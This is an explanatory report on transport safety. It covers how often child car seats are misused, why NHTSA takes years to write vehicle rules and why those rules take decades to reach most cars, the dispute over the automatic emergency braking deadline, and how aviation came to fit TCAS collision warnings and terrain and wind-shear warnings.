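| September 2002 to January 2003 | 3,442 seats in six states | "Critical" errors likely to raise the risk of injury | 72.6% |
| June to August 2011 | Seats in a national sample of 4,167 vehicles | A shorter list of errors | 46% |
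| 2024 | 91,618 seats brought to technicians | Any incorrect installation or use | 67.1% |

The first two figures come from NHTSA's *Misuse Of Child Restraints*, which reports the 2002 survey. Survey teams turned up unannounced at shopping centres, restaurants and clinics to avoid sampling parents who had planned to have a seat checked. The survey covered only six states, so the result may not hold for the whole country.

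For the 2011 survey, certified technicians examined seats in 24 randomly selected areas. Greenwell (2015), in *Results of the National Child Restraint Use Special Study*, explains that NHTSA's experts dropped some errors that earlier surveys had counted, after considering crash data, simulations and sled tests. They did not count a chest clip over the stomach, for example, although technicians saw one on about a third of children in harnesses. NHTSA recommends that a seat move no more than an inch sideways, but the survey counted a seat as loose only if it moved three inches. By that threshold, 17% of forward-facing seats were loose. A two-inch threshold would have raised the figure to about 36%.

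The overall misuse rate also depends on the mix of seats. Misuse was 59% among seats with harnesses and 20% among boosters, which made up about a third of the sample. If boosters had made up half, the overall rate would have been about 40%, with the same misuse rate for each type of seat.

The 2024 figure, from AAA's *Child Passenger Safety Week 2025* (2025), covers only families who went to a technician. They may be more careful than average or may have come because they were struggling, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Technicians also checked about five times as many rear-facing seats as forward-facing ones, whereas the 2011 sample had almost four forward-facing seats for every rear-facing one. AAA reports misuse in 65.5% of rear-facing seats and 80.8% of forward-facing ones. With the 2011 proportions, the combined misuse rate for the two types would be about 78%.

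Misuse may have fallen between 2002 and 2011, since no single change in definition obviously explains a 27-point drop. But nobody can say by how much, or tell from the 2024 figure whether misuse has risen since.

The share of seats with at least one error can be high even when parents do most things right. If correct use takes ten steps and a parent gets each one right nine times out of ten, the chance of getting all ten right is only 35%. In practice, errors tend to occur together in the same seats, which lowers the share somewhat. In 2024, 68.7% of seats with a harness error also had an installation error.

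### Confident and wrong

NHTSA's *National Child Restraint Use Special Study* (2012), which gives early results from the 2011 survey, reports that 90% of drivers were confident or very confident in their installation. A later NHTSA summary of the same survey (2015) gives 73%. Excluding the 12% of drivers with no recorded answer raises the later figure to about 83%, which closes a little over half of the gap.

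Either way, confidence was a poor guide. Among the confident drivers, 45% had made at least one error, compared with 46% of all drivers.

In *Evaluation of Correct Child Restraint System Installation* (2020), Benedick, De Leonardis and colleagues tested 75 people who had used child seats before and 75 who had not. Each person did four trials, with dolls of four sizes and four types of vehicle. In each trial they had to choose a seat, install it and strap in the doll. They chose the wrong type of seat in only 10% of trials but made installation errors in 68% and errors securing the doll in 71%. Experienced users made installation errors in 65% of trials and novices in 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants thought they had secured the doll badly in only 7% of trials.

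Parents probably learn little from experience because, like unbelted drivers, they almost always arrive unhurt, and a badly installed seat looks much like a good one. Some of the errors are also failures of design, since participants got a tight fit in 49% of trials with minivans but only 25% with pickup trucks. The participants were a convenience sample, so the exact rates may not apply to other parents.

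### What the remedies have achieved

Written instructions are the simplest remedy, but many drivers don't read them. In 2011, 61% said they had read the seat's manual, 29% its label and 13% the car's manual, while 15% had read nothing. In the experiment, not using the car's manual was one of the strongest predictors of errors with the doll, although careful people may be both more likely to open a manual and better at the task.

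At inspection stations, trained technicians check seats and show parents how to correct them. The NHTSA review found that hands-on teaching seems to work better than passive instruction, but few families get this help. Drivers in 2011 said that an expert had inspected 19% of rear-facing infant seats, 16% of forward-facing seats and no more than 5% of boosters. AAA cites a 2021 poll in which one parent in five sought expert help. Even if every inspection fixed a seat permanently, a service that reaches a fifth of families could remove only about a fifth of the errors. Parents also tend to visit before the birth or in the child's first year, and not to return when the child moves to a forward-facing seat, the type with the most errors in 2011.

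Engineers tried to make installation easier. By the early 2000s, new cars had to have standard lower anchors, which are metal bars between the back and base of the car's seat. A child seat clips to these bars without the car's belt. New cars also had anchor points for the tether. In 2011, parents used the lower anchors for 87% of rear-facing seats where both car and seat had the fittings.

Only 42% of forward-facing seats used a tether. A lack of anchors was rarely the reason, because 97% of the seats without a tether in use were in positions that had them. In 2024, technicians found the tether unused on 42.5% of forward-facing seats.

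Anchors also brought new errors. Teams in the 2002 survey saw parents clip seats to cargo hooks and wrap tethers around headrests. In the experiment, most people who used anchors to install a seat in the centre used the ones meant for the outer seats. Novices used both the belt and the anchors in 35% of trials, which is usually a mistake because manufacturers rarely design or test seats for both. Greenwell reports that neither method is clearly better, and the surveys do not show that anchors reduced total misuse.

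Laws have worked better at getting children into seats. Among children under 60 pounds, seat use rose from 50.6% in the mid-1990s study to 71.5% in the 2002 survey. The NHTSA review links state laws to higher use and fewer injuries and deaths. A police officer can see from the roadside whether a child is in a seat, but not whether the harness is slack. The review found that education works better when combined with enforcement or cheap seats.

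All these remedies have to be repeated with every generation of parents. An airbag stays in a car once the manufacturer has fitted it, but one parent's skill at installing a seat doesn't help the next family, and it helps even the same family little when the child needs a different seat.

### Leaving the booster too soon

Parents also choose the wrong seat, most often by moving a child from a booster to an ordinary belt too early. In the 2011 survey, the lap belt lay across the stomach or ribs of 37% of children using only a belt, compared with 9% of those in boosters, and the shoulder belt touched the neck or face of 34%, compared with 12%.

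In 2000 Congress asked for a plan to cut deaths and injuries caused by not using boosters among children aged 4 to 8 by a quarter within five years. NHTSA began a national survey in 2006. Werth (2025), in *The 2023 National Survey of the Use of Booster Seats*, describes its eleventh round, in which observers recorded 7,746 children at petrol stations, fast-food restaurants, day-care centres and recreation centres. Children aged 4 to 7 were travelling as follows:

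| Restraint | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Booster seat | 33.6% |
| Forward-facing seat with harness | 35.5% |
| Seat belt only | 17.2% |
| Nothing, or a restraint not used as intended | 13.2% |
| Rear-facing seat | 0.5% |

The booster figure alone understates how many children of this age were in a suitable seat, since a forward-facing seat is also right for many of them. In total, 69.1% were in one or the other, down from 73.2% in 2021. These figures cover the type of seat and exclude most errors in its use, so fewer than 69% were fully protected.

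State laws are slowly starting to define "proper use", as the 2002 survey recommended. *California's New Child Seat Belt Law* (Marsden, 2026) reports that California will do so for children aged 8 to 16 from 1 January 2027. Children may use an ordinary belt only if they can sit right back with their knees bent over the edge of the seat, the shoulder belt across the middle of the chest and shoulder, and the lap belt low on the thighs, and can stay that way for the whole journey.

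### The side-impact test

The federal standard tested seats only in frontal crashes. In 2012 Congress ordered NHTSA to improve protection in side impacts, with a deadline in 2014. NHTSA proposed a test in January 2014 and did not issue the final rule until 30 June 2022.

Two years before that, ProPublica and CBS News had reported that some boosters passed side-impact tests in which dummies were thrown around violently. A House committee then found that makers had misled parents about their testing, as CBS News' *After missing its own deadline, NHTSA announces side-impact crash-test standard* recounts. The federal test simulates a car hitting the child's door at 30 miles an hour. But it covers only seats for children up to 40 pounds, so a booster sold only for heavier children doesn't have to pass it.

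Manufacturers had until 30 June 2025 to comply. Eight of them asked for more time, warning of shortages and citing a lack of sled time at test laboratories. On 30 May 2025 NHTSA proposed a new date of 5 December 2026, when an updated frontal standard also takes effect. The public could comment until 30 June, so the agency could not finish the change before the old deadline. In July NHTSA announced in its *Notice of enforcement discretion* that it would not penalise manufacturers until it published a final rule on the proposal.

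It is unclear whether the new date has legal force. In November 2025 the National Child Passenger Safety Board's *FMVSS 213 Updates* (2025) still listed it as "to be determined", and a copy of the federal docket from February 2026 contains no rule confirming it. Later news reports treat the date as settled. Ahne wrote in November 2026, in *New Car Seat Safety Standards Are Coming to North Dakota December 5th* (2026), that manufacturers must comply by that day. If NHTSA has not confirmed the date, its promise not to enforce the standard still applies. Even if NHTSA did enforce it, the standard would cover only newly made seats, more than fourteen years after Congress's order, and parents could keep using old ones.

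## Why do vehicle safety rules take years to write and decades to reach most cars?

In 2012 Congress ordered NHTSA to write rules on side-impact tests for child seats and on rear seat belt reminders. The agency took ten years to finish the first and twelve and a half to finish the second. Delays like these are normal for NHTSA. The rules then take more time to reach most cars because older vehicles remain in use.

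### How NHTSA writes a rule

NHTSA may start a rule on its own initiative, on an order from Congress, or after a petition from a company or campaign group. Its staff research the hazard and design a test that a vehicle must pass. The law requires a standard to be reasonable and practicable, so they also need evidence that manufacturers can meet it. They then compare the costs with the benefits. If the rule would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews the draft.

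The agency next publishes a proposal and invites comments, which it must consider before issuing a final rule. If it changes the proposal in ways the public could not reasonably have expected, it has to ask for comments again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Once the final rule is out, companies can petition the agency to reconsider it or ask a federal court to strike it down. A rule can take legal effect 30 days after publication, but manufacturers usually get several years to comply.

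NHTSA took more than six years to write a rule on electronic odometer records, a far simpler matter than airbags. It started in spring 2013, published a proposal in March 2016 and finished in October 2019, nearly six years after the deadline Congress had set. Official reviews probably account for little of that time, since the agency's procedures allow an average of 20 days for the Secretary of Transportation to review a draft and 30 days for the White House. Research, testing and drafting take much longer.

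### How late are the rules?

GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) tracked 22 rules that Congress had ordered in laws of 2012 and 2015. By April 2022, NHTSA had finished six, published proposals for seven and opened another six. It had not formally started the other three. All six finished rules were between five months and nearly six years late.

The agency's own count, in NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report*, looks much better:

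| Law | Rules ordered | Done by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 21 | 17 |
| 2015 | 25 | 17 |
| 2021 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 57 | 38 |

NHTSA's count and the auditors' count can't be compared directly. For the laws of 2012 and 2015, NHTSA lists 46 orders and the auditors list 22, because the auditors left out minor changes and rules that involved no real policy decision. NHTSA also counts an order as complete once it has done what the order literally requires. For example, Congress asked for an early notice about seatback strength, so NHTSA marked that order complete when it published the notice, although no new seatback standard exists.

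NHTSA did speed up after 2021. It issued 37 final rules in three years, including some that Congress had not ordered, and attributed this partly to extra funding from the 2021 law.

### Why are they late?

GAO's auditors asked the officials responsible for five of the rules what had slowed them down. For four of the five, officials cited the priorities of the agency or the administration. NHTSA began work on seat belts for coaches in 2009, before Congress asked for a rule, and missed the 2013 deadline by less than five months. By contrast, a rule on notifying owners of recalls electronically as well as by post stalled after the 2016 proposal because priorities had shifted and the lawyers who might have worked on it were busy with the Takata airbag recall. Of the 47 rules that NHTSA opened between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020, 42 were deregulatory. During that time, a presidential order required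 agencies to name two existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one.

Some rules are also hard to write. In 2015 Congress ordered a standard under which drivers could reset tyre-pressure monitors after changing or rotating the tyres, but not in a way that stopped the monitors from detecting a flat tyre. The rule was due in December 2017. Seven years later NHTSA was still researching how to satisfy both conditions.

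The auditors' main criticism was that NHTSA set a timetable for reviewing each draft but often had none for the research and writing that came before. This is a sensible complaint, but the evidence for it is limited, because the auditors compared the agency's habits with a project-management guide and did not show that rules with a timetable finished sooner. NHTSA accepted the recommendation, but GAO still listed it as open in early 2026. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports on a bill that would make such timetables compulsory.

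Shortages of money and staff are a simpler explanation. In 2021 NHTSA had $23.8 million for rule-making, about 2% of its budget and slightly less in real terms than in 2012. The agency had about 600 employees when the auditors reported that it had finished six of 22 rules. The number rose to 790 in 2024 and then fell to 554 by January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sidley, a law firm, reads the government's July 2026 agenda as favouring rules for self-driving vehicles and giving most others low priority.

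Delay can occasionally be useful. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, defends the slow progress of a rule requiring automatic braking on heavy lorries. Drivers fear that an 80,000-pound lorry will brake for no reason, and in 2023 NHTSA began investigating such incidents on some Freightliner lorries after 18 complaints. Eighteen complaints don't show how common the fault is, but they are a good reason to look into it before requiring the device. But waiting helps only if someone uses the time to find the answer, and the investigation was still open more than three years later. The article also describes a delay with no obvious benefit. NHTSA proposed tougher tests for truck tyres in 2010 and Congress set a deadline of October 2015, but the rule is still unfinished.

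### How long a device takes to reach most cars

A device that comes with every new car spreads through the fleet only as fast as owners replace their old ones. In the simplest model, owners replace 6% of all cars each year, chosen at random, and every new car has the device. The share of cars with the device after t years is then:

share = 1 − 0.94ᵗ

The model predicts that half of cars will have a newly required safety feature after 11 years, and 95% after 48. It is easy to use, but its predictions for the later years are badly wrong.

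Insurers have better figures. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) combines data on each model's equipment with registrations going back to 1976. It uses these to estimate how many cars drop out of registration at each age and to project the fleet to 2050.

| Device | First model year | Share of registered vehicles in 2023 | Expected to reach 95% |
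|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% | 2034 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 |
| Automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians | 2011 | 21% | 2046 |

Stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding or spinning. Manufacturers offered it for 16 years before NHTSA required it on all new light vehicles from September 2011. By 2004 it was standard on 23% of models and optional on another 14%, but only about 7% of the vehicles on the road had it available. That 7% is slightly too high as a measure of how many vehicles had the device, because it includes cars on which it was an option.

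Stability control is a good test of the random model. According to Automotive Fleet, the institute found that it had reached a quarter of registered vehicles after 16 years, or in 2011, just as the requirement began. From there, two simple assumptions about which cars owners scrap give very different results. Both use the 6% replacement rate:

| | Owners scrap cars at random | Owners scrap the oldest cars first | The institute's figures |
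|---|---|---|---|
| Share in 2015 | 41% | 49% | 50% (an earlier forecast) |
| Share in 2023 | 64% | 97% | 80% |
| Year it reaches 95% | 2055 | 2023 | 2034 |

If owners scrapped cars at random, the last few per cent of the fleet would take a long time to get a new safety device, because more and more of the scrapped cars would already have it and replacing them would not raise its share. In reality most scrapped cars are old, so in the first years nearly every new car replaces one without the device, and the share rises by almost six points a year. The rise slows later because some people keep a car for 25 or 30 years. The random model is acceptable for the first half of the fleet, but it predicts that the last part will take about twenty years longer than it does.

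The institute once estimated that stability control would take 34 years to reach 95% of vehicles, which would have been in 2029. In 2024 it forecast 2034 instead. The date may have moved partly because owners are keeping cars longer, since the institute found that the rate at which cars leave the road has been falling for thirty years.

Writing a rule faster means the safety device spreads through the fleet sooner, by roughly a year for each year saved if few new cars would have had the device without the rule. But it does not shorten the roughly two decades between requiring the device in new cars and nearly every car on the road having it.

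### The braking pledge of 2016

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Manufacturers began selling it in the 2006 model year. In 2016 the IIHS and NHTSA persuaded 20 of them to promise that nearly all their new vehicles would have it by 2022.

All 20 companies kept the promise slightly late, fitting automatic braking to at least 95% of their vehicles by the end of 2023, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French. The system spread about as fast as stability control, which was backed by a legal requirement. Automatic braking was available on 39% of models in 2015 and 88% in 2023, while stability control went from 37% of models in 2004 to all but the largest pickup trucks in 2013.

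A pledge to fit a device does not set a standard for how well it works. The IIHS found in 2022 that the systems performed worse at night. Axios reports that by 2025 AAA's tests showed better detection of pedestrians in the dark, but large differences between models.

### The 2024 rule and its deadline

In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic emergency braking and set a minimum performance standard for it. The agency published a proposal in June 2023 and a final rule in May 2024, two and a half years after the order, which is fast by its standards. The proposal would have given manufacturers about four years to comply, but the final rule gave them until September 2029.

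The automatic emergency braking rule requires a vehicle to avoid hitting a car ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles an hour without any help from the driver. The vehicle must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and start braking automatically for other vehicles at speeds of up to 90 miles an hour and for pedestrians at up to 45. NHTSA estimated that each year the rule would cost $354 million, save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries. It put the net benefit over the vehicles' lifetimes at $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion.

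The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, petitioned the agency in June 2024 to reconsider. It called the 62-mile-an-hour requirement almost impossible to meet with available technology, according to Expansión's *Armadoras advierten que el frenado a 100 km/h es un objetivo inalcanzable* (2024). It also argued that cars would brake long before their drivers expected and be hit from behind.

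A car that brakes at 0.9 times gravity, about the limit on a dry road, needs more than 40 metres to stop from 62 miles an hour, so it has to start braking about 1.6 seconds before it would hit a stationary car. From 31 miles an hour, it can wait until 0.8 seconds before. A driver needs about the same time to swerve round the obstacle at either speed. At high speed, the car may therefore have to brake hard while an alert driver still intends to steer, and the sensors have to be certain about an object much farther away. This is a serious objection, but test data are needed to show how often such conflicts would occur on real roads.

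NHTSA accepted parts of the petitions in November 2024 but left the rule largely unchanged. The National Law Review reports that the Alliance sued on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump took office and ordered agencies to review rules that had not yet taken effect. In February the court put the case on hold at the government's request. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the judges that it was preparing to give manufacturers two more years to comply.

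### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers and companies that finish or alter vehicles. Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for evidence on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking.

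The agency's notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, gives another reason. Manufacturers settle a vehicle's design years before they sell it, and American law requires them to certify for themselves that it meets the standards. If they can't certify a model by the deadline, they can't sell it. The Alliance welcomed the proposal but also wants the requirements changed, and warned that companies might otherwise drop some models.

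The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety sees no need for the delay. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) points out that manufacturers had more than five years to comply and still have almost three left, and that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The group also finds it odd that the government is hurrying to put driverless cars on the road when they depend on automatic braking.

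The 90% figure is weaker than it sounds, because it counts any system, including those that fail the rule's tests. The comparison with driverless cars is also imperfect, since many carry more sensors than an ordinary family car. AAA's results are better evidence for the campaigners. If some models detect pedestrians at night much better than others, the weaker ones could improve with existing methods, at extra cost. But the results don't show that any affordable car can stop reliably from 62 miles an hour. The agency could have moved the deadline for that test alone and kept 2029 for the pedestrian tests at lower speeds.

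We can use NHTSA's estimates to put an upper limit on the deaths the delay would cause. If a fleet made up entirely of compliant vehicles saves 360 lives a year, each model year saves about 360 over its time on the road. Two model years without the standard would then mean up to about 720 more deaths, spread over the decades in which people drive those cars. The real number would probably be lower, because many new cars will meet part of the standard anyway.

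Manufacturers have won more time on other finished rules, including the one on belt reminders. In December 2024 NHTSA issued a rule on event data recorders, which store information about a crash, and in November 2025 NHTSA (2025) proposed phasing it in until September 2031. The agency also encourages manufacturers through its five-star ratings, to which it planned to add pedestrian braking for the 2026 model year. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that the agency postponed the addition to 2027 after the Alliance complained that it had not published the test procedures.

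The braking deadline remains September 2029 unless NHTSA issues a final rule changing it, and the public has 60 days after the proposal is published to comment. The institute forecasts that 95% of vehicles will have automatic braking by 2045, but that counts every system, however well it works. Stability control is on course to reach 95% of vehicles 23 years after its deadline. If cars that meet the new braking standard spread at the same rate, they would reach that share in about 2052 under the present deadline and 2054 under the proposed one.

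## How long did aviation take to fit collision and terrain warnings?

Five years after the final rule, every American airliner with more than 30 seats had a system to prevent mid-air collisions. Aviation regulators can make airlines fit a device to aircraft they already fly, whereas car safety rules cover only new cars. But it still took 37 years from the crash that started the search for a system until all these airliners had one, and most of that time passed before the rule.

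On 30 June 1956 a United Air Lines DC-7 and a Trans World Airlines Super Constellation collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Most airliners then flew under visual rules, with pilots responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1989) reports that only 2 of the 20 centres controlling traffic between airports had radar in 1955. After the crash the airline industry began its first concerted effort to build a warning device.

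### Why the early designs failed

Engineers first tried devices that would detect other aircraft without relying on equipment aboard them. These devices could not reliably keep two aircraft apart, because if both pilots climbed they might still collide. The aircraft need a radio link to coordinate which one climbs.

John Morrell of Bendix, an electronics company, contributed the lasting idea of measuring collision danger by time, dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 37.5 seconds left, and so do two small planes 2.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 240 knots.

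By the early 1970s several manufacturers had collision-warning devices that worked in staged encounters between test pilots. The FAA and the airlines concluded that near busy airports the devices would sound so many needless alarms that crews would stop trusting them. In 1971 witnesses asked two House subcommittees to make such equipment compulsory, and the FAA replied that the equipment was not ready. The agency had until then only followed and supported the industry's work, but after the hearings it spent four years testing systems from Honeywell, McDonnell Douglas and RCA.

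Each of these systems protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment. If a share p of all aircraft carry a device, and any two aircraft are equally likely to meet, the device covers p² of encounters, or 4% when 20% of aircraft are equipped. The FAA estimated that 190,000 aircraft would need Honeywell's device, at a total cost of $600 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Collision-Avoidance Gear* (1986).

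A better idea was to use the transponder, a radio that answers signals from air traffic control radar. Airliners, military aircraft and many private planes already had one. In 1974 engineers demonstrated a device that sent the same signals to other aircraft and used the replies to work out the danger of collision. An airline could protect its own aircraft without waiting for others to buy the device. If all aircraft had transponders and 20% carried the device, then when two aircraft met, at least one would have it 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²).

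In December 1975 one of the FAA's chief researchers recommended an alternative to Honeywell's collision-avoidance system, although he thought Honeywell's could be highly effective by 1983 or 1984. James Pope, an FAA official, accused the agency of dropping Honeywell's better system to suit its own long-term plans, and later claimed that 770 people had died in collisions the system could have prevented. The Department of Transportation found no mismanagement, and the FAA wrote that GAO had twice found his allegations baseless.

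Pope's figure of 770 deaths is hard to accept. In those years only two mid-air collisions in American airspace involved large airliners, at San Diego in 1978 and at Cerritos, California, in 1986. They killed 226 people, so most of the 770 must have died in smaller aircraft or abroad. Both airliners collided with small private planes, so Honeywell's device would have helped only if private owners had carried it too. In 1986 an association of owners and pilots saw no demand even for the simplest warning device, at $4,000 to $15,000.

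The transponder design caused further delay because the signals interfered with each other in crowded airspace, and the first solution needed expensive equipment on the ground. In June 1981 the FAA chose an improved version that needed no ground equipment, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

### How TCAS works

TCAS sends out a radio signal every second. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply, usually with their altitude, and the computer calculates the distance from the time each reply takes. From several replies it estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, report that pilots hear "traffic, traffic" when 20 to 48 seconds remain, depending on altitude, and an instruction such as "climb, climb" when 15 to 35 seconds remain. After the first warning, they can look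 for the other aircraft on a display.

If both aircraft have TCAS II, the version for airliners, the two computers exchange messages so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. TCAS II never instructs a pilot to turn, because its antenna measures direction too roughly to determine which way is safer.

The calculation assumes that the pilot reacts within 5 seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute. With 25 seconds' warning, the aircraft gains about 460 feet, or only about 340 feet if the pilot takes 10 seconds to react. When Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory monitored the Boston area in 2005 and 2006, 13% of pilots told to climb responded as the calculation assumes. Another 63% responded correctly but too slowly or gently, and 24% went the wrong way. Some of those who went the wrong way probably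 had the other aircraft in sight and saw no need to follow the instruction.

In 1986 the airline pilots' union called TCAS II dangerous and wanted the FAA to go straight to TCAS III, a more advanced version that would also tell pilots to turn. The FAA went ahead with TCAS II, and TCAS III never entered airline service.

### From the 1987 law to the last airliner

Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype of the collision warning system TCAS on passenger flights from November 1981, with the display hidden from the pilots. The pilots did not fly with a visible display until March 1987. By then the Cerritos collision had killed 82 people. Within three weeks of the collision, the head of the FAA announced that the agency would require TCAS rather than leave its use voluntary.

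Congress passed a law requiring collision avoidance systems on 30 December 1987, and the FAA issued its final rule in January 1989. Airlines had to equip every passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991. The FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989) records that half of the 70 commenters were worried about the timetable. The Office of Technology Assessment was concerned that airlines might equip their whole fleets before discovering a serious fault, so it recommended equipping 15% to 30% of the fleet during 1990 and watching the results.

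Congress extended the deadline by two years, and in April 1990 the FAA required large airlines to fit TCAS to 20% of their aircraft by the end of 1990, half by the end of 1991 and all by the end of 1993. By autumn 1992 about 70% of American airliners had it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1992). About a year after the deadline, Lopez, a reporter for Flight International, wrote that every airliner covered by the rule had TCAS except Concorde, which was exempt for technical reasons.

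The phased schedule let engineers find faults before every aircraft had the system. Crews reported unnecessary alerts at low altitude and when aircraft were levelling off, and engineers published revised software in May 1993.

| Stage | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Complete by June 1956, after fatal collisions since the 1940s | 0 |
| Evidence | Investigation of the 1956 crash | About 1 |
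| Remedy | June 1956 to October 1988, when the FAA published its equipment standard | 32 |
| Mandate | September 1986 to January 1989 | About 2, nearly all during the remedy stage |
| Uptake | January 1989 to December 1993 | 5 |

The remedy stage accounts for about 86% of the delay. FAA engineers told the Los Angeles Times that the work involved "every damned problem you can think of". An airline official blamed the government for holding back money from its aviation trust fund, while members of Congress blamed the FAA and the cost to industry. A good design was unlikely before the mid-1970s, by which time most aircraft an airliner might meet had transponders. The five years between the two Piedmont trials are harder to excuse, because the FAA had a prototype flying in 1981 and a first standard in 1983.

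### What TCAS achieved

Kuchar and Drumm put the worldwide rate of mid-air collisions among jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the rate in 1970. Because flying hours more than quadrupled over the same period, the yearly number of collisions fell by less, roughly 60%. Better radar and stricter procedures explain part of the decline.

Estimates of the effect of TCAS alone come from modelling. GAO's *Air Safety* (1988) reported an FAA finding that TCAS II would cut the risk of near collisions by 58%. A later FAA booklet puts the reduction above 90%. Some of the difference probably comes from better software and the spread of transponders that report altitude. Without altitude reports, TCAS II can warn a pilot but cannot tell the pilot to climb or descend. Collisions are too rare to test these estimates quickly. By the rule of three, airlines would need 300 million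 flight hours without a collision to show a rate no higher than one per 100 million hours. In the mid-2000s, that was more than seven years of the world's jet flying.

### Terrain and wind-shear warnings

Ground proximity warnings took far less time to require than collision warnings. The device uses a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, to warn crews who are about to fly a sound aircraft into a hill. Between 1971 and 1974, four American airliners hit the ground or a sea wall while approaching Juneau, Boston, Charlotte and Washington, and about 360 people died. The FAA issued its rule in December 1974, the month of the Washington crash, and gave airlines a year to comply. It could move quickly because engineers had already built the device, which needs no equipment on other aircraft. In the next two decades, no domestic airline crash of this kind killed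 as many people as even the least deadly of those four.

The first ground proximity warning system relied on an altimeter that points straight down, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after the warning sounded, and 159 people died. The system's successor compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can give a crew up to a minute's warning. The FAA required it in March 2000, with a deadline of March 2005 for existing aircraft. That deadline came nine years after the Cali crash and thirty years after airlines installed the first system, with its known blind spot.

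Wind shear is a sudden change in the speed or direction of the wind. The most dangerous kind comes from a column of sinking air that spreads out near the ground. An aircraft crossing it meets a headwind and then a tailwind, and loses lift when it is too low to recover. Crashes caused by wind shear killed 113 people in New York in 1975, 153 near New Orleans in 1982 and 137 at Dallas in 1985. The FAA ordered warning equipment in 1988, and airlines had mostly installed it by the mid-1990s, about 18 years after the New York crash and eight after the Dallas crash.

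According to an often-quoted NASA count, wind shear at least partly caused 26 American accidents and 620 deaths between 1964 and 1985. Since then, one American airliner has crashed fatally after flying into a microburst, a column of sinking air. It crashed at Charlotte in 1994, killing 37 people, after its warning device failed to sound. Pilot training and better airport radar also helped reduce the number of accidents.

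### The fault that the TCAS mandate left open

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 collided above Überlingen, Germany. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, although both aircraft had working collision avoidance systems (TCAS).

An air traffic controller had let a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane come too close to each other. Forty-three seconds before they collided, he told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, the Russian crew heard an instruction to climb from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, and the DHL crew heard an instruction to descend. The DHL pilots followed TCAS and the Russian pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

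TCAS can reverse its instructions when a conflict worsens, but the version in use did so only under strict conditions. Only the aircraft with the lower identification number could start a reversal, and that was the Russian one. Its computer calculated as if the crew were climbing as instructed, so it predicted a safe miss until the last few seconds. A reversal would probably have failed even if the DHL aircraft had had the lower number, because the software blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in height, and these two stayed that close throughout.

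Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic in Europe, funded researchers who proposed using the aircraft's actual movement in the calculation and dropping the 100-foot condition. Monitoring in Europe found ten events of the same type, from which Eurocontrol estimated that such encounters happened there more than 50 times a year and would cause a collision about every four years. Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory found two more events near Boston.

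The fix then went through the stages again:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Near miss in Japan that exposed the same fault | 2001 |
| Überlingen collision | July 2002 |
| Standard for the revised software, version 7.1 | June 2008 |
| Required in new aircraft in the European Union | March 2012 |
| Required in existing aircraft there | December 2015 |

More than 13 years passed between the collision and the last deadline, over twice as long as airlines took to install the original system after the 1989 rule. The American regulator didn't order a similar replacement across the fleet. In its booklet on version 7.1, it wrote that it expected older versions to stay in use "for the foreseeable future".

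If Eurocontrol's estimate was right, Europe should have had about two more such collisions in the nine years before new aircraft had to carry the revised software, but it had none. There was roughly a one-in-ten chance of that by luck alone. Pilots had also learned from Überlingen to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller, and that change in training probably reduced the risk long before the software did.

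### Aircraft that broadcast but cannot receive

The 1989 rule also did not cover cargo-only or military aircraft. Congress did not order collision-avoidance equipment for large cargo aircraft until April 2000, more than three years after a Saudi airliner and a Kazakh cargo plane collided in India. Several countries began equipping their military transports after a German and an American military aircraft collided off Namibia in 1997.

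A newer system called ADS-B has similar gaps. ADS-B Out continually broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In receives broadcasts from other aircraft and shows them to the pilot. In 2010 the FAA ruled that aircraft in busy airspace must have ADS-B Out from January 2020. It did not require ADS-B In, although the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American air accidents, had recommended it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

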